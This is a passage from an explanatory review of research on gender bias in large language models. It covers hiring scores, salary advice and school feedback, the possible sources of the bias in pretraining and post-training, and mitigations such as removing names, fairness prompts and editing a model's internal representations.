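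In *FAIRE* (2025), GPT-4o's résumé scores across ten occupations show no clear pattern. Résumés with women's names scored higher in five occupations, including engineering (by 0.05 points) and agriculture (0.10), while those with men's names scored higher in three, including healthcare (0.08), which is the reverse of the stereotype. The average gap was 0.01 points in women's favour. These figures need some caution because the scores listed for men under GPT-4o mini are identical to those under GPT-4o in all ten occupations, which looks like a copying error.

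Occupation therefore explains some null results and some of the differences between studies, but not a consistent preference for one gender across dozens of jobs.

### Differences between models

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested 13 models on the same task and found gaps ranging from 1.92 points in men's favour to 5.80 points in women's. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi also gave each of their models the same advertisements, and those models differed even more. The choice of occupations can't explain either spread, so the model itself must matter.

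The age of the models seems to explain part of the disagreement. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only one of the 13 models that favoured men, was also the only one that favoured White candidates, while every model with a significant preference for women dates from 2024 or later. That preference may have weakened since. GPT-5.4 mini showed no gap, Gemma 4's was under a fifth of a point, and the six models in the PNAS study averaged close to zero. Vohra and Ravikiran's null results with five recent models also fit this pattern. But the PNAS study found opposite gaps in different occupations that cancelled out in the average, and it was the only study that examined enough occupations to detect this.

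Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement either. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but was among the models that scored women higher in An and colleagues' study. The two studies used different résumés, and one required a yes or no while the other required a score. OpenAI also released several versions of the model under the same name. A claim like "GPT-3.5 favours men" is therefore incomplete without the task and the date.

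### Rating one candidate or choosing between two

Rozado's study allows a direct comparison, because the same models both chose between CVs and rated them singly. They chose women 56.9% of the time, but rated them only negligibly higher when scoring each CV on its own.

These two results are compatible. Suppose that repeated ratings of one CV vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and that a woman's name adds 0.05 points. If the model picks whichever of two equally good CVs would get the higher rating, it picks the woman with probability

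Φ(0.05 / (0.2 × √2)) ≈ 0.57

where Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below the given number of standard deviations. In single ratings, a gap of 0.05 points would disappear among differences of a point or more between candidates. A choice between equals has no such differences, so even a slight leaning settles many of the cases.

The format therefore helps explain why some audits find large effects and others small ones, but it explains much less about which gender the models favor. Rozado made models choose between a man and a woman, as did Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi, but the two studies had opposite results. A model's slight preference is more likely to become a decision when a teacher asks which of two students should get a prize or the last open place in an advanced class than when the teacher asks for a comment on one student.

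### Pay favours men more consistently

The audits agree more when the model is asked to recommend a salary. The PNAS study found lower pay recommendations for women, even though women's average scores were the same as men's. The audits by Keita and colleagues and by Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also mostly found higher pay figures for men or boys.

A 2026 study from Harvard and MIT had a similar result. Its researchers examined 86,000 replies from AI models and found that pay advice for identical candidates varied with gender, according to Scripps News' *Interactive* (2026), which presents this as a disadvantage for American women. *Study finds AI gives men and women different salary negotiation advice* (Broderick, 2026) discusses what this means for people who use a chatbot to prepare for a negotiation. Scripps News calls the advice to men and women "very different", but this is a journalist's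 description and can't be compared with the 1.6% in the PNAS study.

One possible reason is that a question about pay is partly factual. Women earn less than men on average, and a model that predicts what an employer would offer may reproduce that gap even if it rates the two candidates equally. Whatever the cause, an audit of scores can't replace an audit of salaries. The school equivalent may be a model that gives Emily and James the same mark but predicts different futures for them.

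The pattern has exceptions, such as the opposite gaps that Tonneau and colleagues found when they changed the gender cue.

### A name or a stated gender

The PNAS study ran a similar check, replacing the statement of gender with a man's or a woman's name. In five of the six models, women still got lower pay recommendations than men in occupations with wide pay gaps, but GPT 5.4 showed the opposite tendency. An audit that tested only GPT 5.4, and only with names, would have contradicted the rest of the study.

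When Rozado added a line to each CV stating the candidate's gender, the models' preference for women grew. This fits the evidence from essay feedback, where labels also had larger effects than names. But a stronger cue doesn't always widen the same gap, as the reversal in GPT 5.4 shows.

Names and statements of gender also appear in different situations. A recruiter's software usually passes on a name, so an audit that uses names is closer to ordinary screening. A job seeker asking for advice may well write "I'm a woman applying for...", and the results for stated gender are relevant to that user.

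### Subjects in place of occupations

School subjects have gender stereotypes too, so a model's gender gaps in physics and English could cancel out, as gaps in different occupations do in hiring. This is an inference from hiring, and nobody appears to have tested it on school reports or marks. Evidence from human teachers supports it only partly. In Otten's German data, teachers' grades favoured girls in every subject, though the size of the advantage varied widely.

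Testing the idea takes more records than an overall audit does. In the earlier invented example, the marks under a girl's and a boy's name differed by an average of 0.12 points out of 20, and the differences had a standard deviation of 0.9. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap, an auditor would need about 440 records in each subject. With eight subjects and a Bonferroni correction, the number rises to about 720 per subject, or nearly 5,800 in total.

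An auditor can look for opposite gaps with fewer records by testing the difference between the gaps in two subjects. If girls lose 0.12 points in physics and gain 0.12 in English, the gaps differ by 0.24, and about 220 records in each subject would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The auditor would have to choose the two subjects before seeing any results, because picking the most extreme pair afterwards would make chance variation look like a pattern.

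The finding about hidden gender signals may apply to schools too. A teacher might use an LLM to write Emily's termly comments and, two years later, paste them into another LLM to draft a university reference. Deleting her name then would not remove "lovely", "supportive" or any other word the first model used because of it. The grades and attendance in school records might reduce the difference, since specific facts made the women's and men's résumés more alike in the PNAS study. But the teacher's note in Emily's record is only three short sentences, so most of the words describing her character still come from the model.

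## Where the differences may come from

If a chatbot repeatedly calls Emily "lovely" and James "strong", the pattern could have at least four sources. The pretraining text may describe girls and boys that way. The people who wrote or rated example answers in post-training may have preferred such descriptions. The developer may have tried to correct a bias and gone too far, or a school or software company may have added an instruction that brings the difference out. All four can produce the same comments, so researchers need more than a finished model's outputs to tell them apart.

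### Associations in the pretraining text

If the pretraining text contains many school reports that call girls a pleasure to teach and few that say so about boys, the model becomes more likely to use that phrase after "Emily". Gaps that come from pretraining should follow familiar stereotypes, as the occupation pattern in the PNAS study does, and should exist before post-training. Post-training could also produce stereotyped gaps, because the people who rate a model's answers may hold the same stereotypes as the people who wrote the pretraining text.

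Most stereotypes are hard to check against reality, since nobody can measure how "supportive" girls are, but stereotypes about age are easier to check. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compared online portrayals of women and men with US census data, which show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. In nearly 1.4 million images and videos, the women appeared younger. The study also examined GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model from 2019 that had pretraining but no post-training. It placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chief of staff", on one scale from female to male and another from young to old. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed similar patterns.

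In June 2024, researchers asked GPT-4o mini to write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's and 16 men's names. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. Résumés without a name fell in between. The model then scored the résumés out of 100 and rated older candidates higher. Age raised men's scores slightly more than women's, by an extra 0.04 points per year, or 0.8 points over 20 years. Young women scored higher than young men, so the model did not simply favor men.

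The same skew appears in online media, in a model with only pretraining and in a modern chatbot, so the training text is a plausible source. This doesn't prove the link, because GPT-4o mini had also been through post-training. Guilbeault and colleagues leave the causal mechanism to future research. According to Stanford University (2025), the researchers criticize companies for relying too much on simple filtering. A filter that deletes sexist sentences would miss this skew, since each picture of a young woman or sentence about one is harmless by itself.

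### Stereotypes that direct questions miss

A model can reject a stereotype when someone asks about it and still act on it elsewhere. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used an existing test whose questions, such as which of two people did something, can't be answered from the information given. GPT-4 correctly responded that there wasn't enough information 98% of the time. It also overwhelmingly disagreed with statements like "women are bad at managing people".

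The researchers then used two indirect tests. In the word association test, the model writes one of two labels, such as "boy" or "girl", next to each word in a list. In one reply, GPT-4 gave "boy" to five of the seven science and mathematics subjects (physics, astronomy, engineering, maths and geology) and "girl" to five of the seven other subjects. All eight models linked science with boys. In the decision test, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to give Ben the management workshop, as did most of the other models.

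Post-training probably taught the models to recognize questions about prejudice without erasing what they had learned in pretraining. Consistent with this, the models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word association tasks, where the purpose is less obvious. However, Bai and colleagues tested only finished models, so they couldn't observe whether post-training hid existing biases. Forcing the models to choose between two labels also enlarges small leanings, as a choice between two candidates does in hiring audits. A request for a school report resembles the indirect tests in that the teacher doesn't mention gender bias, so the model has no cue to avoid it.

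### Examples and ratings in post-training

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Reinforcement learning often follows. In a common version, raters compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process can lead the model to assess girls and boys differently even if the raters don't intend it.

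Suppose, as an invented example, that a warm comment and a brisk one are equally likely for both students before reinforcement learning. Raters prefer the warm comment 55% of the time when it is about Emily and 50% of the time when it is about James. The reward model typically turns such a preference into a difference in score,

Δr = ln[p / (1 − p)]

where p is the share of raters who choose the warm comment. The difference is 0.20 for Emily and zero for James. If training then reached the theoretical optimum of the standard method, the odds of a warm comment would become

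odds after = odds before × e^(Δr/β)

where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.2, the probability of a warm comment rises to 73% for Emily and stays at 50% for James. A five-point leaning among the raters has become a 23-point gap in the model. With β at 1, the gap would be only five points.

Bias from the examples and ratings used in post-training should appear or change between the pretrained model and the finished one. It may also differ between companies that pretrained on similar text but hired different raters. Similar gender gaps at several companies don't rule out this source, because many developers use the same public data sets for supervised fine-tuning. A deliberate fairness correction would also change the model during post-training, so timing alone can't distinguish it from bias in the examples and ratings.

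### Fairness corrections that overshoot

Developers use post-training to reduce biases they know about, for instance by adding examples in which women and men get equal treatment. A correction that suits one task may be too strong for another. Suppose that after pretraining a model scores women 3 points below men as electricians and 1 point above them as nursery teachers. If post-training raises women's scores by 3 points in every occupation, it closes the gap for electricians but widens the one for nursery teachers to 4. Overcorrection like this would produce a preference for women in many occupations, and probably similar preferences for other groups that developers were trying to protect. Pretraining text alone could also produce a preference for women in jobs that women usually hold.

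The school-district audit by Gaebler and colleagues found a pattern that fits an overshoot. An earlier version, *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024), describes the design. The researchers obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in Texas through a public records request and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, which they transcribed. They made eight versions of each application, one female and one male for each of four groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). Each combination of race and gender had 20 names. Titles and third-person pronouns changed with the name, so the audit did not test names alone. The researchers also replaced each applicant's college with one of three similar Texas universities, chosen at random, because a women's college or a historically Black one would have revealed the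 applicant's gender or race.

Each model read the job description, the résumé and the interview. It then summarised the applicant's strengths and weaknesses, rated professionalism, experience and fit, and gave a hiring recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire"). The published version covers 11 models available in July 2024, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models slightly favoured women over men and non-White candidates over White ones. *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* converts these gaps into differences in hiring rates of a few percentage points, which are largest when only candidates with the top rating would be hired.

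The pattern persisted in each of the repeat tests on GPT-3.5, which used reworded prompts, left out the summary, left out the interview, or added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance. It also persisted when a mostly White district in West Virginia replaced the racially diverse one in Texas, so the model was probably not matching candidates to the local population.

Gaebler and colleagues say the cause is unclear, but they hypothesize that the disparities come from post-training intended to correct bias. The audit can't test this because it compared only finished models.

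Another possible explanation for the gender result is that the models absorbed people's association of schoolteaching with women, who made up 67% of the real applicants. The result for race is harder to explain this way, because Bai and colleagues found that models tended to associate Black people with negative words, which would suggest lower ratings for Black candidates. A stereotype about teachers also wouldn't explain Rozado's finding that models preferred women across 70 professions. An overshoot therefore remains plausible, but a better test would compare models before and after post-training.

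### Instructions from the school or software company

A school product's stored prompt may include an instruction such as "Be warm and encouraging, and adapt your tone to the student." This doesn't mention gender, but it requires the model to choose a tone to suit Emily. Associations from pretraining could then affect the comment more than if the prompt had simply asked for one.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar effect in hiring. Models that appeared fair in simple tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% when the researchers added realistic context, such as a description of the company's culture or a demand for selective hiring. A deployer's instructions may therefore bring out a bias that the deployer didn't request.

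Stored instructions can also tell a model when to disregard a name. Eloundou and colleagues published the message that ChatGPT received when a user had saved personal information, such as a name, under Custom Instructions. The message described the information as irrelevant to 99% of requests and told the model to acknowledge it only when a request was directly related to it. ChatGPT's Memory feature could also supply a name from an earlier conversation. In both cases the name is the user's, so a teacher's own name could be a gender cue in a request about Emily or James.

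If the product's instructions to the model cause the gap, it should shrink when an auditor sends the same records to the same model without those instructions. Two products built on one model could also show different gaps, but extra post-training by one of the companies could cause that difference too. To tell these causes apart, the auditor would need to change the instructions while keeping the exact model fixed, which most outsiders can't do with a finished school product.

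### Stereotypes formed during a conversation

Models can also develop group preferences that were in neither the training text nor the instructions. *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Princeton and the University of Chicago, uses a hiring game that psychologists designed for people. The model fills 40 vacancies in an imaginary city. For each one, it chooses among four candidates, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learns whether the choice was a success. The jobs fall into four classes based on how much warmth and competence people associate with them, with doctors in one class and janitors in another. Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job.

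A model that happens to choose a Tufa as a doctor will probably see the Tufa succeed. If it keeps choosing Tufas as doctors, it never learns that the other groups would have done just as well. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each group became tied to particular jobs with a stratification index,

SI = 2 − H

where H is the average entropy, in bits, of the groups' distributions over the four job classes. If each group works in only one class, H is 0 and SI is 2. If every group is spread evenly, SI is 0. Random choices gave an SI of 0.25, because with only about ten jobs per group some unevenness arises by chance.

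Human players scored 0.84 on the index of how much they separated the groups. The leading models averaged 1.39, the score for a group with 85% of its jobs in one class and the rest in another. OpenAI's o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored over eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when both answered without writing out their reasoning first. These models date from 2025 or earlier.

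The group assigned to each job usually varied between runs, about as much as it did among human players. If the models had merely preferred the sound of "Tufa", they should have kept making the same assignments. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception. Its assignments were more consistent when it answered directly, so a fixed preference may have contributed. The candidates also appeared in the same order each time, so a position effect could look like a preference for a group.

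The game made it easy to form a false impression because almost every choice succeeded and the model knew only each candidate's group. When the success rate was lowered to 10%, most models separated the groups less. In a related task about resettling refugees, adding each person's age and education lowered the index by 0.70 on average. A school record contains far more information than a group label, so the effect on students could be much weaker.

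A gender difference could arise if a teacher used one long conversation to ask the model for a leader for each group project and report how each leader did. After a few successes, the model might keep suggesting boys for science projects, or keep suggesting girls, depending on which it suggested first. An ordinary paired-name audit would miss this because it starts a new conversation for every record.

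### Comparing models before and after post-training

The most direct way to separate pretraining from post-training is to give the same records to a model at both stages. The effect of post-training on the gender gap is then

λ = [Y(F) − Y(M)] after − [Y(F) − Y(M)] before

where Y is the score or the rate of selection. A pretrained model, often called a base model, tends to continue a prompt instead of obeying it, so researchers usually have to restrict its answers to a fixed format. A written school comment is therefore much harder to compare across stages than a choice between two candidates.

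*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) ran this comparison on ten models released in 2025 or later whose base versions are public, including Gemma 3, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The researchers created ten pairs of candidates for each of 76 occupations, then varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest gender, race and age. Each model chose which candidate to interview 20 times for each version of a pair, with each candidate listed first half the time, for a total of 121,600 requests per model at each stage.

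Post-training shifted the models in favour of women by about 1.1 percentage points on average. Much of the shift came from Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3, whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Without it, the average shift was 0.5 points, which was still statistically significant. Of the ten models, Nemotron comes closest to having overcorrected, but it already favoured women before post-training, so correcting a bias against women can't be the whole explanation.

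Post-training nearly eliminated the race gap in two models. Gemma 3 and Granite 4 had gaps of 7.1 and 6.5 points against Black candidates before post-training, and −0.2 and +1.0 after it. In the other models, post-training had almost no average effect on the race gap. These results don't support the idea that post-training generally overshoots by a large amount, although the models tested are newer and mostly smaller than those in the Texas audit.

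The clearest change from post-training was a drop in the selection rate of older applicants, which no fairness correction would aim for. The rate fell by 3.6 points on average, and it fell in eight of the ten models. Bone and colleagues examined intermediate versions of Olmo and traced the drop to supervised fine-tuning, the stage that also most improved the model's ability to choose candidates whose skills and background matched the job. Post-training can therefore add a bias as a side effect of making a model better at its task. In the study by Guilbeault and colleagues, GPT-4o mini gave older candidates higher scores, but those candidates probably also had more experience, whereas Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation date.

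OpenAI's comparison gives the strongest evidence that post-training reduces stereotypes. Eloundou and colleagues tested four GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-type models after supervised fine-tuning, then tested the final versions, which had also undergone reinforcement learning. They used 19 tasks, including solving maths problems and writing recommendation letters, and changed only the user's name. GPT-4o rated how often differences between the replies matched harmful gender stereotypes. The final models' ratings were roughly 3 to 12 times lower, and a line fitted across all the tasks put them at about a fifth of the earlier level.

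In one of their examples, a user asks, "What is 44:4". Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini told "Melissa" that this was a ratio of adults to infants and told "Anthony" that it concerned chromosomes in genetic algorithms. The final model told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11. A single pair could differ by chance, but the example suggests that one reason for the improvement is that a model that answers correctly has less room to guess what a user means from their name.

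The finding is limited partly because OpenAI tested its own models. The comparison also began after supervised fine-tuning, so it can't show what that stage added or removed. It counted stereotypes in replies to users, not higher or lower marks for someone a user asked about, so a model could stop stereotyping its users and still favour women in hiring. Small differences in style also remained in the final GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o judged the reply to the woman's name simpler in language in 52.1% of comparisons and more positive and encouraging in 50.3%, where 50% would mean no difference.

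Two studies of smaller models suggest that post-training changes some associations and leaves others in place. *SPAGBias* (2026) tested which gender Llama 3 8B associated with different places. Before instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning, the model strongly associated every place with men. Afterwards it associated some of them with women, but it was still far from neutral. A shift like this could come from a correction, the influence of ordinary examples, or both.

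*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) followed OLMo 2 1B, a very small model, through later stages of post-training. It measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences in which one is more stereotypical than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 0.5 would indicate no overall leaning. The gender score was 0.647 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.659 after training on preferred answers, and between 0.647 and 0.656 during reinforcement learning. These figures are consistent with a set of 320 gender pairs in which the model's preference switched in no more than four. The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, and such training is unlikely to change a model's gender associations.

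OpenAI's large reduction and OLMo's lack of change may be consistent, because one study measured what models wrote to users and the other compared the probabilities a model assigned to sentences. Post-training may change what models write much more than it changes those probabilities, as the indirect tests by Bai and colleagues also suggest.

### Tracing outputs to training text

Comparing stages can show when a bias appeared, but not which documents or ratings caused it. Researchers can look for the source by checking the training materials for the same association. *SPAGBias* counted how often words for places and words for men occurred together in C4, a large public collection of web pages, and compared these counts with the model's associations. It also gave its prompts to two public reward models and recorded which gender received the higher reward for each place.

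For school comments, a researcher could search the published training text of an open model such as OLMo for phrases like "a pleasure to teach" and count the girls' and boys' names nearby. If the counts matched the bias in the model's comments, that would still be only a correlation, because the phrase might be rare in school reports but common in some other kind of writing that affected the model more. To test for causation, the researcher could train two copies of a small model, one on the original text and one on text with girls' and boys' names swapped at random in the school reports, and compare their comments. This is impractical for outsiders to do with ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't publish the training data and full training runs are extremely expensive.

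Some evidence comes from research on a related kind of bias, cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. Bone and colleagues cite work by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, which found that pretraining affected these biases most and instruction tuning had a secondary effect. It is unknown whether the same is true of gendered tone in school feedback.

### Altering the model's internal representation of gender

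As a model processes a prompt, it represents the text at each layer as a long list of numbers. Researchers can look for a direction in those numbers that corresponds to gender. A simple method averages the lists for prompts about women, does the same for men, and subtracts one average from the other. After scaling the result to length 1, they can remove the gender component from any list h:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

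Here v is the gender direction and h · v measures how far h lies along it. If removing this component makes Emily's and James's comments more alike, the model was using it to produce the difference. Researchers can also add a multiple of v to h, which they call steering, to see whether a stronger gender signal increases the difference.

Changing or removing the direction that represents gender inside a model has had mixed results so far. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) used a more elaborate method to find this direction, and changing it reduced gender bias in models' predictions. In *Fair on the Surface?* (2026), removing the direction from two Qwen models made their book and film recommendations differ more between women and men. The researchers suggest that the removal destabilized the process that generates recommendations. A model may also store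 gender in several places, so that deleting one copy changes how it uses the others.

The differences may come from how models represent expertise rather than gender itself. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) identified a direction for expertise in models' internal representations and found that steering along it changed how often they chose to hire a candidate. The internal signals differed by race and gender even where hiring rates did not directly show the difference. A model could therefore treat two candidates alike in a simple audit while representing one as more expert, and a different prompt might lead that difference to affect its decision.

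Such experiments can show that a model uses a gender signal, but not which stage of training it came from. To find out, a researcher would have to repeat the experiment on saved versions of the same model, starting with the base model. If the base model already linked a girl's name with "lovely", and removing the gender direction weakened that link, the signal would more likely have come from pretraining. If the link appeared only after supervised fine-tuning, the next step would be to examine the example answers used in that stage.

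## What happens when the name is removed or the model is told to ignore it

A teacher who worries that Emily and James are getting different comments can delete the name, tell the model to ignore it, or check every comment before sending it. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computers can also edit its internal representation of gender. Deleting the name is the most reliable option, but it leaves every other gender cue in place. Telling the model to be fair has worked poorly in most tests.

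### Removing the name

If both records say "Student A" instead of Emily or James, the prompts are identical and can't produce a systematic difference. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, using 60 American résumés that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had rewritten in the standard Japanese format. They gave each résumé 12 women's and 12 men's first names in turn, and five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. Women's scores averaged 0.16 points higher. When a filter replaced the names with a placeholder, the gap almost disappeared.

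Removing the name had to eliminate any gender gap, because the name was the only difference between the versions. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how well the filter would work on records with other gender cues. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so the results without names cover only the other four models. A plainer substitute such as "Student A" might avoid these refusals, but the researchers didn't test one.

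School records usually contain more cues than these résumés did, such as pronouns and the names of single-sex teams. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) concludes that deleting explicit personal details is not enough to make hiring fair, because hobbies and activities can still signal a candidate's background.

Word choice can also be a cue to gender, though a weak one in text that people wrote. Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, used 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology. They hid the names and changed every male word to its female counterpart, so that all the applicants became "she". They trained a small language model to guess each applicant's real gender. It correctly identified 40% of the women and 74% of the men, an average of 57%, where random guessing would average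 50%. Its overall accuracy was 63%, lower than the 69% it would have scored by always guessing "man". Before the words were changed, it had correctly identified nearly everyone. Words such as "delightful" and "children" pointed to women, and "military" and "humble" to men. Masking the most telling words lowered the average only to 56%.

Text written by an LLM can reveal much more. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) tested AI-written German résumés without names or gendered wording. A statistical program still identified the gender in 82.5% of ChatGPT's résumés, 87.7% of Gemini's and 67% of those from Qwen 8B, a smaller model. A small, stable set of preferred words distinguished the résumés by gender, not a general contrast between warmth and drive. As in the PNAS study, the wording still revealed gender, so a teacher should delete the name before a model writes anything about the student.

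A model may not use a gender signal in the text when it judges someone, and tests of this can mislead. *Beyond the Name* (2026) ran 41,717 paired comparisons of résumés on nine open models. When the models had to choose one of two candidates, the selection-rate ratio was 0.39, as if one group were chosen only 39% as often as another. The ratio came from the answer format and the order of the candidates, not from bias.

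### Guessing gender from student writing

A scoring program can treat girls and boys slightly differently without receiving any names. In *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, Kwako and Ormerod (2024) trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to score essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. It scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys whose essays had received the same score from human raters. The gap doesn't show whether XLNet or the raters were fairer, but removing names could not have closed it.

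The researchers then checked whether the internal numbers XLNet used for scoring also predicted the student's gender. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect prediction. Kappa ranged from 0.06 to 0.28 across topics, excluding one with only seven test essays. With equal numbers of girls and boys, a kappa of 0.25 means guessing right about 62% of the time. Girls wrote longer essays, averaging 432 words against 404, but predicting gender from length alone gave a kappa of only 0.058. Kwako and Ormerod couldn't tell whether XLNet used the gender information in its scores.

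GPT-4o seldom guesses a student's gender from an essay when it can answer "uncertain" instead. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, gave it 5,592 essays from the same collection and asked it to label each writer male, female or uncertain. It answered "uncertain" for about 92% of the essays and was right about 92% of the time on the rest. It guessed most often (13.5%) on essays about compulsory extracurricular activities and least often (4.4%) on essays about phones at school, perhaps because students writing about activities mention their own hobbies.

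Post-training may have made GPT-4o cautious about guessing gender, so these figures don't measure how much it could infer if it had to choose. But when it scored the essays in separate sessions, gender differences in its errors were close to zero. Overall, those differences also didn't clearly vary between essays whose writer's gender it had guessed correctly and the rest. Writing style therefore seems to be a minor source of gender bias in GPT-4o's marks. Written feedback may be more sensitive, judging by the essay edits Du and colleagues tried.

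### Telling the model to be fair

Telling a model to ignore gender leaves the name in the prompt. In the Japanese experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues tested only one wording, which told the models to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only skills, experience and achievements. The gap in women's favour went from 0.162 to 0.137 points. Using a statistical model, they estimated the instruction's effect at −0.023, with a confidence interval from −0.068 to +0.021, so it may have removed up to two fifths of the gap, or none of it.

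In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) tested two changes to the prompt. In one, they asked the model to give reasons for its answer. In the other, they added a sentence about upholding the company's values of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating everyone fairly. Seven models from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three sizes of LLaMA 2, acted as hiring managers for 120 résumés. They answered separate questions about how qualified the candidate was, whether to hire them, and what to pay.

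With the original prompt, the models were 14.5% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé, but five of the seven tended to offer women less pay. Neither change consistently reduced these gaps. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

The study may have missed partial improvements because it measured bias as 1 minus the p-value of a gender difference. With thousands of replies, a large gap and a gap half that size can both have p-values close to zero, so they would count as equally biased.

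Other attempts have had similar results. In the PNAS study, asking the models to be neutral changed almost nothing, while asking them to favour women went too far. Keita and colleagues gave models the role of a senior HR expert with formal ethics or fairness training. Compared with the regular recruiter role, the pay gap grew in some models and shrank in others. The expert role also had more experience and a more structured method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of mentioning fairness.

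### When a realistic prompt brings the gap back

Fairness instructions can appear to work because the test is too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks asked models from 2025 or earlier whether to interview candidates, using about 110 real IT résumés with different names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four fairness instructions, ranging from a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal to a three-paragraph statement that warned against favouring any group.

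With a simple prompt, the gender gap was close to zero in most models, although GPT-4o still favoured women by 3.8 percentage points on average. When the researchers added a description of Meta's culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of applicants, gaps appeared in favour of women and Black candidates. The gaps were of similar size after the researchers deleted the diversity-related passages from Meta's description, so those passages were not the main cause.

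The study's headline gap of up to 12 percentage points mainly concerns race. Gender gaps were usually smaller. When the prompt included the Meta description and demanded selectivity, gender gaps averaged 7.8 points in both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though individual instructions produced gaps as large as 14 points. Every prompt contained a fairness instruction, so the experiment shows that gaps can persist despite one, but not how large they would have been without it.

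### Editing the representation of gender

Karvonen and Marks then changed four open models internally, in these steps:

1. At every layer, they found a gender direction, u, by much the same averaging method as in the previous section, using short invented scenarios about women and men.
2. They found the midpoint, b, between the two groups' average positions along that direction.
3. While the model read a résumé, they moved its internal numbers, h, to that midpoint at every layer and every token:

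h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

If women average 2 along the gender direction and men average 6, every candidate is set to 4, the midpoint. Removing the gender component would instead put everyone at 0, which may be far from any value the model normally produces. Doing this to the Gemma 3 models damaged them so badly that they couldn't give valid answers.

The researchers made the same edit for race. The table shows women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points, averaged over the four fairness instructions. The realistic prompt is the one with Meta's description.

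| Model | Simple prompt | Realistic prompt | Realistic prompt, edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +0.2 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.9 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.2 | +2.0 | +1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | +6.8 | +2.4 |

The edit reduced the gap in all three models that had a clear one. In most cases, it lowered general ability only slightly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, Mistral's score fell by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's fell by 3.7.

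The edit could also change how many people got an interview. With the realistic prompt, Gemma 3 12B's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67%. Women's and men's rates each rose by more than 12 points, several times the gap between them that the edit was meant to correct. An employer would have to check that the edited model still applied a sensible standard.

Later research hasn't settled how reliable such edits are. Removing a gender direction can even widen a gap, as the earlier test on book and film recommendations showed. *Fairness Pruning* looks for individual neurons that react differently when only a demographic detail in the prompt changes. It covers models of up to 3 billion parameters and focuses on locating bias, so it doesn't retest this method. Kwako and Ormerod proposed a similar edit for essay scoring but didn't try it. Teachers who use ChatGPT or Gemini can't edit the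 model, and the results for yes-or-no interview decisions may not apply to the tone of a school comment.

### Checking comments one at a time

A careful teacher can catch a wrong grade, missing advice or an odd phrase, but will find it much harder to notice a difference in how often a model uses an ordinary word, because each comment is reasonable on its own.

If the earlier invented figures for "pleasure" (30% for Emily and 22% for James) applied to all girls and boys, a class of 15 girls and 15 boys would average 4.5 uses of the word for girls and 3.3 for boys. In nearly a quarter of such classes, the word would appear more often for boys. A teacher would need about 470 comments for each gender to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional test. Even then, the comments would describe different children, and the girls might have been more pleasant to teach.

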